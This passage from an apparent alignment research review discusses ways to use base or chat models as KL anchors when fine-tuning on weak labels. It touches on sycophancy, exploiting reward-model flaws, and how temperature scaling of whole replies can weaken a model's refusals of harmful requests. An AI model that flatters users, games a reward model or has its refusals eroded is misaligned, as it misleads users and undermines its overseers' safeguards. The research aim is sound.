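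In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had a base model use ICM to label survey questions as the people of a given country, or the supporters of a given US party, would answer them. A chat model then received the labeled questions as worked examples and predicted the group's answers to new questions. Its accuracy was 71.7% for countries and 81.9% for political groups, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% when the examples came from the real survey. Replacing the ICM labels with equally accurate but less coherent ones lowered accuracy by about 8 points for both.

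So ICM can find a group's opinions as readily as the truth. The moral judgments that Alizadeh and colleagues used also record what people think, so a model that predicts human opinion would do well on them. ARC's human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe, could produce perfectly coherent labels. In the forum discussion, the mentor of the follow-up work said the method's value would depend on cases where a model's prediction of what people want to hear differs from what it represents as true.

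In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave the Llama 3.1 8B base model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a line saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most of the methods they tried, including bootstrapping and several kinds of probe on the model's activations, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The larger drop for the professor's opinion fits the earlier finding that base models defer to claims in a prompt.

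The same problem arose when the prompt contained no one else's opinion. Canavan and colleagues asked a model whether statements by politicians and other public figures were factually correct, using a dataset in which political leaning and accuracy were unrelated. Although the question was about accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better.

Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM or fine-tune any model on the labels in these tests. Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapping, which takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. They tested only base models, so the results do not show whether a chat model would have resisted the professor any better.

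Canavan and colleagues also tested methods on a mix of mathematics solutions and political value judgments that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the value judgments scores near the middle. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the mathematics, which is 50% when a method treats both kinds of claim alike. Every method without correct labels for the task scored below 60%, even though some ranked the mathematics solutions well. Training a student on labels like these would push it toward firm answers to questions that the base model can't answer reliably.

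## Ways to make a base model usable as a reference

A base model continues text, so its answer to a question depends on what kind of document the prompt seems to come from. It has no chat template, and nobody has trained it to refuse harmful requests. A developer using one as an anchor must first get it to answer in a usable form, and most ways of doing this bring back some of the human judgments that using a base model was supposed to avoid.

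### One question in two framings

The anchor's answer is roughly an average over the kinds of document that the prompt could belong to:

P(yes) = sum over document types *d* of P(*d* | prompt) × P(yes | question, *d*)

Suppose a base model is asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and it would give "yes" a probability of 0.7 in a collection of home remedies and 0.1 in a medical reference work. If the prompt reads like a page of health tips, the model might assign 80% probability to the first kind of document and 20% to the second, so "yes" gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the same question is written in the style of a medical exam, the weights might reverse, and "yes" gets 0.22. With a weak label of 0.6 and λ = 0.5, forward KL moves the student to 0.59 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, so the framing alone determines whether the student favors "yes".

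*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, on TruthfulQA with different prompts. When the prompt contained six example questions and answers, 28.4% of its answers were true. An instruction to avoid common myths, and to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, raised this to 57.0%. But the share of answers that were both true and informative stayed at about a quarter or less, so the whole gain came from uninformative replies. An anchor that must choose between "yes" and "no" cannot decline to answer, so the instruction might not improve it at all.

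Base models also often fail to answer. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 what a list in a short program was for, the model wrote four multiple-choice options and did not pick one. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes base models that repeat the question, make up further questions or add background.

When a base model puts most of its probability on continuations other than "yes" or "no", a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary would pull the student toward those continuations. Suppose the anchor gives "yes" 0.12 and "no" 0.08, with the remaining 0.8 spread over other continuations. A student that says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% agrees with the anchor about the claim, yet its divergence is log(1/0.2), or about 1.61. If "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers, a student that gave "yes" 0.9 when the anchor gave it 0.6 would have about a seventh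 of that divergence. For a yes-or-no task, the developer can fix this by rescaling the anchor's two probabilities to sum to 1 before calculating the penalty, but there is no equally simple fix for free-form replies.

### Prompting the base model

The simplest option is to put example conversations before the question, without changing the base model's weights. Anthropic tried this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), using 14 invented conversations totalling about 4,600 words. Two of the researchers wrote them quickly, before anyone had built the tests. The assistant in the conversations was polite and accurate but never refused a request. Even so, the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, and their text became less toxic. The prompt reduced the abilities of small models but had little effect on those of large ones.

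The same paper's context distillation, which moves the effect of a prompt into the model's weights, already has the form of an anchor:

loss = KL(base model with prompt ‖ model without prompt)

This is forward KL toward a prompted base model. Anthropic calculated it on ordinary text, but a developer could add the same term to the loss on weak labels. If the anchor receives the example conversations and the question, and the student receives only the question, the student would not need the long prompt after training.

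Lin and colleagues used a much shorter prompt, which they call URIAL. It consists of a general description of a helpful, honest assistant and three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all. GPT models scored the replies from 1 to 5:

| Llama 2 70B | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, simple template | 3.70 | 3.78 | 1.50 |
| Base, URIAL with one example | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.88 |
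| Base, URIAL with three examples | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 |
| Chat model | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 |

With the simple template, the base model scored very low on safety, so a KL penalty toward it on harmful requests would weaken a student's refusals. URIAL nearly removed that problem. One of its three examples is a request for ways to torture a friend who stole money, with a reply that expresses sympathy, raises the ethical issues and suggests constructive steps.

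Much of the improvement came from the style of the examples and the description of the assistant. On the smaller Llama 2 7B, plain examples raised safety only from 1.57 to 1.97, while URIAL raised it to 4.29. Lin and colleagues modelled their examples on ChatGPT's replies because people like them, and adapted the description from the one for Llama 2's chat model. The prompt therefore reflects human approval, even though the weights were never trained on it. The GPT judges may also have rewarded the familiar style. In OpenAI's earlier tests, human raters saw a larger remaining gap. They preferred InstructGPT, which was tuned with RLHF, to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt 71% of the time.

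Choosing a prompt can be a form of preference tuning. To find that GPT-3 prompt, two OpenAI researchers each spent an hour writing candidates, and the one whose replies scored highest with the reward model was chosen. For an anchor, the developer should instead use a plain quiz format and select it using questions with known answers. Averaging over several wordings, as the AI agents in Anthropic's automated researcher study did, also makes the result depend less on any one wording.

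The choice between base and chat anchors can matter even though tuning changes few words. A verdict often takes only one early token, so a small share of changed tokens can contain most of the changes in judgment. When Lin and colleagues had Llama 2's 7B chat model write replies, 77.7% of its tokens were also the base model's first choice at that point, and 92.2% were among its top three. The changes were mainly to style words such as "However" and "Thank", and mainly near the start of a reply. But the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written, and once a reply begins "No, Facebook did not", both models will tend to finish it the same way. Mistral's tuned 7B model made this error, while its base version with URIAL gave the correct answer, that the company had become Meta.

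### The SFT checkpoint as the KL reference

In RLHF, the usual KL reference is the SFT checkpoint. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an RLHF software toolkit, presents a per-token penalty for moving away from the SFT model as part of the classic method. The penalty is meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. OpenAI used a penalty weight of 0.02 for InstructGPT.

An SFT reference answers questions in the expected form and refuses what its examples trained it to refuse. It also reflects the judgment of the people who wrote those examples, about 40 contractors in OpenAI's case. The stage-by-stage tests showed that it can already be about as sycophantic as the preference-tuned model.

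Preferences can also affect an SFT checkpoint before preference tuning begins. OpenAI trained its main SFT models for 16 passes through the data, although their loss on held-out examples started to worsen after one, because longer training raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings. It then used the reward model's scores to pick the final checkpoints. The models that started RLHF were trained for only two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. A developer choosing an SFT anchor should therefore find out how its makers selected it.

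OpenAI also tried the base model as the KL reference. RLHF had lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, two reading comprehension tests, and the researchers wanted to know whether a stronger KL penalty would prevent this. With the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 as the reference, even a penalty weight of 2.0, 100 times the default, did not fully restore the scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. They report similar results with the SFT model as the reference.

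That is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two KL references, and it found no advantage for the base model. But it used one small model and measured reading skills. It did not test whether either reference kept the model from learning the raters' mistakes, and preventing that is the main reason to prefer a base anchor.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* avoids the question of format by using the student's own starting checkpoint as the reference. The method runs reinforcement learning on a weak model and rewards the student according to how that training changed the weak model's probabilities. At the optimum,

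π(*y*) ∝ π_start(*y*) × (π_after(*y*)/π_before(*y*))^(1/α)

where "before" and "after" refer to the weak model and α is the penalty weight. Any bias that the weak model had both before and after training cancels out. On a mathematics competition, a 7B student improved from 56.7% to 63.1%, while training it to imitate the final weak model lowered it to about 50%. The weak model had learned from checkable answers, however. If it had trained on human approval, the ratio would contain the raters' errors, and the method would pass them on.

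### Mixing pretraining text into training

OpenAI had more success with a method called PPO-ptx. (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm, and "ptx" refers to the pretraining text.) The model maximises

reward − β log(π(*y*)/π_SFT(*y*)) + γ × (average log-probability of pretraining text)

with γ = 27.8. Apart from a constant, the last average equals −KL(pretraining text ‖ π), so it is a forward-KL anchor to the text that the base model learned from. It doesn't require a copy of the base model, but it does require the pretraining data. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time.

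*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives these results for the 175B models. The first three rows use prompts with worked examples, and the TruthfulQA rows count answers that were both true and informative:

| Test | Base | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1 score) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
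| HellaSwag, choosing an ending | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| TruthfulQA, example questions | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| TruthfulQA, instruction and examples | 24.2% | 20.6% | 58.8% | 31.5% |

Adding pretraining text to the training restored most of the lost reading ability, which the KL penalty had failed to do. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the models only on the prompts used for RLHF, while the pretraining text covers far more subjects and formats. Human raters liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without pretraining text.

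On TruthfulQA, the pretraining text undid some of RLHF's gains. The effect was larger in the 1.3B model, whose score with example questions fell from 52.4% to 28.5%, most of the way back to the base model's 19.3%. However, the 175B model improved from 38.2% to 49.4% when the prompt contained only the instruction. The results still support the theoretical worry about false beliefs copied from the web.

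PPO-ptx keeps the reward model and the SFT reference, so both sources of human judgment remain. A developer could use the pretraining term alone with weak labels. This term would help preserve the student's general knowledge and internal features, but it would not directly oppose a wrong label on a question that the pretraining text doesn't cover. Outside developers often can't try this because they don't have the pretraining data. Yang and colleagues note, for example, that the data for Llama 3.1 is not public.

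### Training the base model and moving the change

A developer can also do the training on a base model and add the instruction-following ability afterwards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, fine-tune the base model, take the change in its weights, and add that change to the chat model:

new weights = chat + (trained base − base)

They justify this by how close the two models' weights are. Their measure divides the sum of the absolute differences by the sum of the absolute weights of both models, and it was 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B. This means the differences add up to about 3% of the total absolute size of the base model's weights. Small differences in weights can still matter a great deal, as this pair's calibration results on MMLU showed.

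Wu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 instruction examples and averaged their scores on 19 tests of mathematics, code and knowledge:

| Model | Chat model, no further training | Chat model, trained directly | Shadow-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |

Direct training damaged the Qwen3 chat models, and Shadow-FT avoided the damage. For the other two models, Shadow-FT was hardly better than direct training. In one run with Qwen3 8B, the chat model started with a loss 22.6% higher than the base model's and a gradient more than three times as large. Wu and colleagues interpret this as resistance from the chat model's earlier instruction tuning.

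For weak-to-strong fine-tuning, the attraction is that the student would learn from the weak labels as a base model, with a base anchor and no mismatch in format. The drawback becomes clear when the formula is rearranged:

new weights = trained base + (chat − base)

The second term contains everything that instruction and preference tuning changed, including any sycophancy. Using the base model protects the weak-label training, but the finished student still inherits the chat model's habits. Wu and colleagues also chose training examples with high rewards, so approval influenced the data too. They did not train on weak labels or test for refusals or sycophancy.

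One possible compromise is to add back only part of the second term. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) tested this kind of scaling on existing chat models, without any new task. Moving several model families partway back toward their base versions improved their performance on classic language tasks when given worked examples, but made them somewhat worse at following instructions. A partly tuned model is therefore a plausible anchor for a task with a fixed format, though its calibration and agreement with users would need testing first.

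Other variants use more of the chat model. *GIFT*, by Ruan, Du and colleagues, also trains the base model and merges the result into the chat model, but it uses the chat model's confidence in each token to guide the training. This could transmit a chat model's overconfidence to the student. *Soro* (2026) averaged its own instruction-tuned Tajik-language model with Google's Gemma 3 chat model, and found that about 20% Gemma worked best at both sizes tested. In the terms used here, that is weight interpolation with a chat anchor at λ = 0.2. The averaging helped to recover general abilities, but it also mixes in Gemma's preference tuning, which is a drawback for a developer worried about approval.

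Weight changes taken from another model can make a base model usable even when its own chat version is unavailable. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues added the weight changes from instruction-tuning Llama 3.0 8B to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose by 46.9% without further training and surpassed that of Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model. The transfer also carries over the older model's preference tuning.

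### Rescaling a chat anchor

The remaining option is to keep the chat model and soften its probabilities with a temperature. This is useful when no base model is available, and Xiao and colleagues point out that developers often have access only to the final tuned model. The anchor keeps the chat model's accuracy and ability to follow instructions, but it also keeps every answer that preference tuning changed.

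A temperature can also weaken refusals if the developer applies it to whole replies. If we treat refusing as a single yes-or-no choice, dividing the log-odds by 2.5 lowers the chat model's probability of refusing a harmful request from, say, 0.98 to 0.83. The anchor then complies about one time in six instead of one in fifty. Applying the temperature only to tokens that express a verdict, such as "yes" and "no", leaves refusals unchanged.

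### How raw are released base models?

All the base-model options assume that the base model has learned little from assistants or their users' approval. This assumption is less safe than it was for GPT-3. Mid-training for the Olmo 3 base model included instruction data, and any web text collected after chatbots became popular may contain chatbot replies. If a company doesn't release its training data, outsiders can't measure how much of it came from chatbots.

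Measurements of the models give some indirect evidence. On questions about a user's opinions, the base models behind SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 sided with the user clearly more often than the older OpenAI base models that nostalgebraist tested. Assistant text in the newer training data could explain part of the difference, but the two tests also used different questions and scoring methods. Yang and colleagues extracted sycophancy directions from both base checkpoints and finished models, and reached the same conclusions with either about which training data was sycophantic. They also cite research that tracked "persona vectors" (directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits) and found that these had largely formed and stabilized by early mid-training, before developers usually save the base model.

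For a family like Olmo 3, a developer could use a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, before the instruction data was added. This anchor would lack the skills gained in mid-training, and it might still have been trained on chatbot text from the web. Comparing it with the released base model on the same questions, with and without a user's opinion, would show whether avoiding the added instruction data was worth the loss of skill.

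Methods that add or average weights need the base model's weights, so they cannot be used when the developer has not released them, as with Qwen 3 32B. A KL penalty on a yes-or-no answer can still be used, because it needs only the anchor's probabilities for the two answers. Those can come from a base model of a different size or family, if that model is accurate enough on the subject to be a useful anchor.
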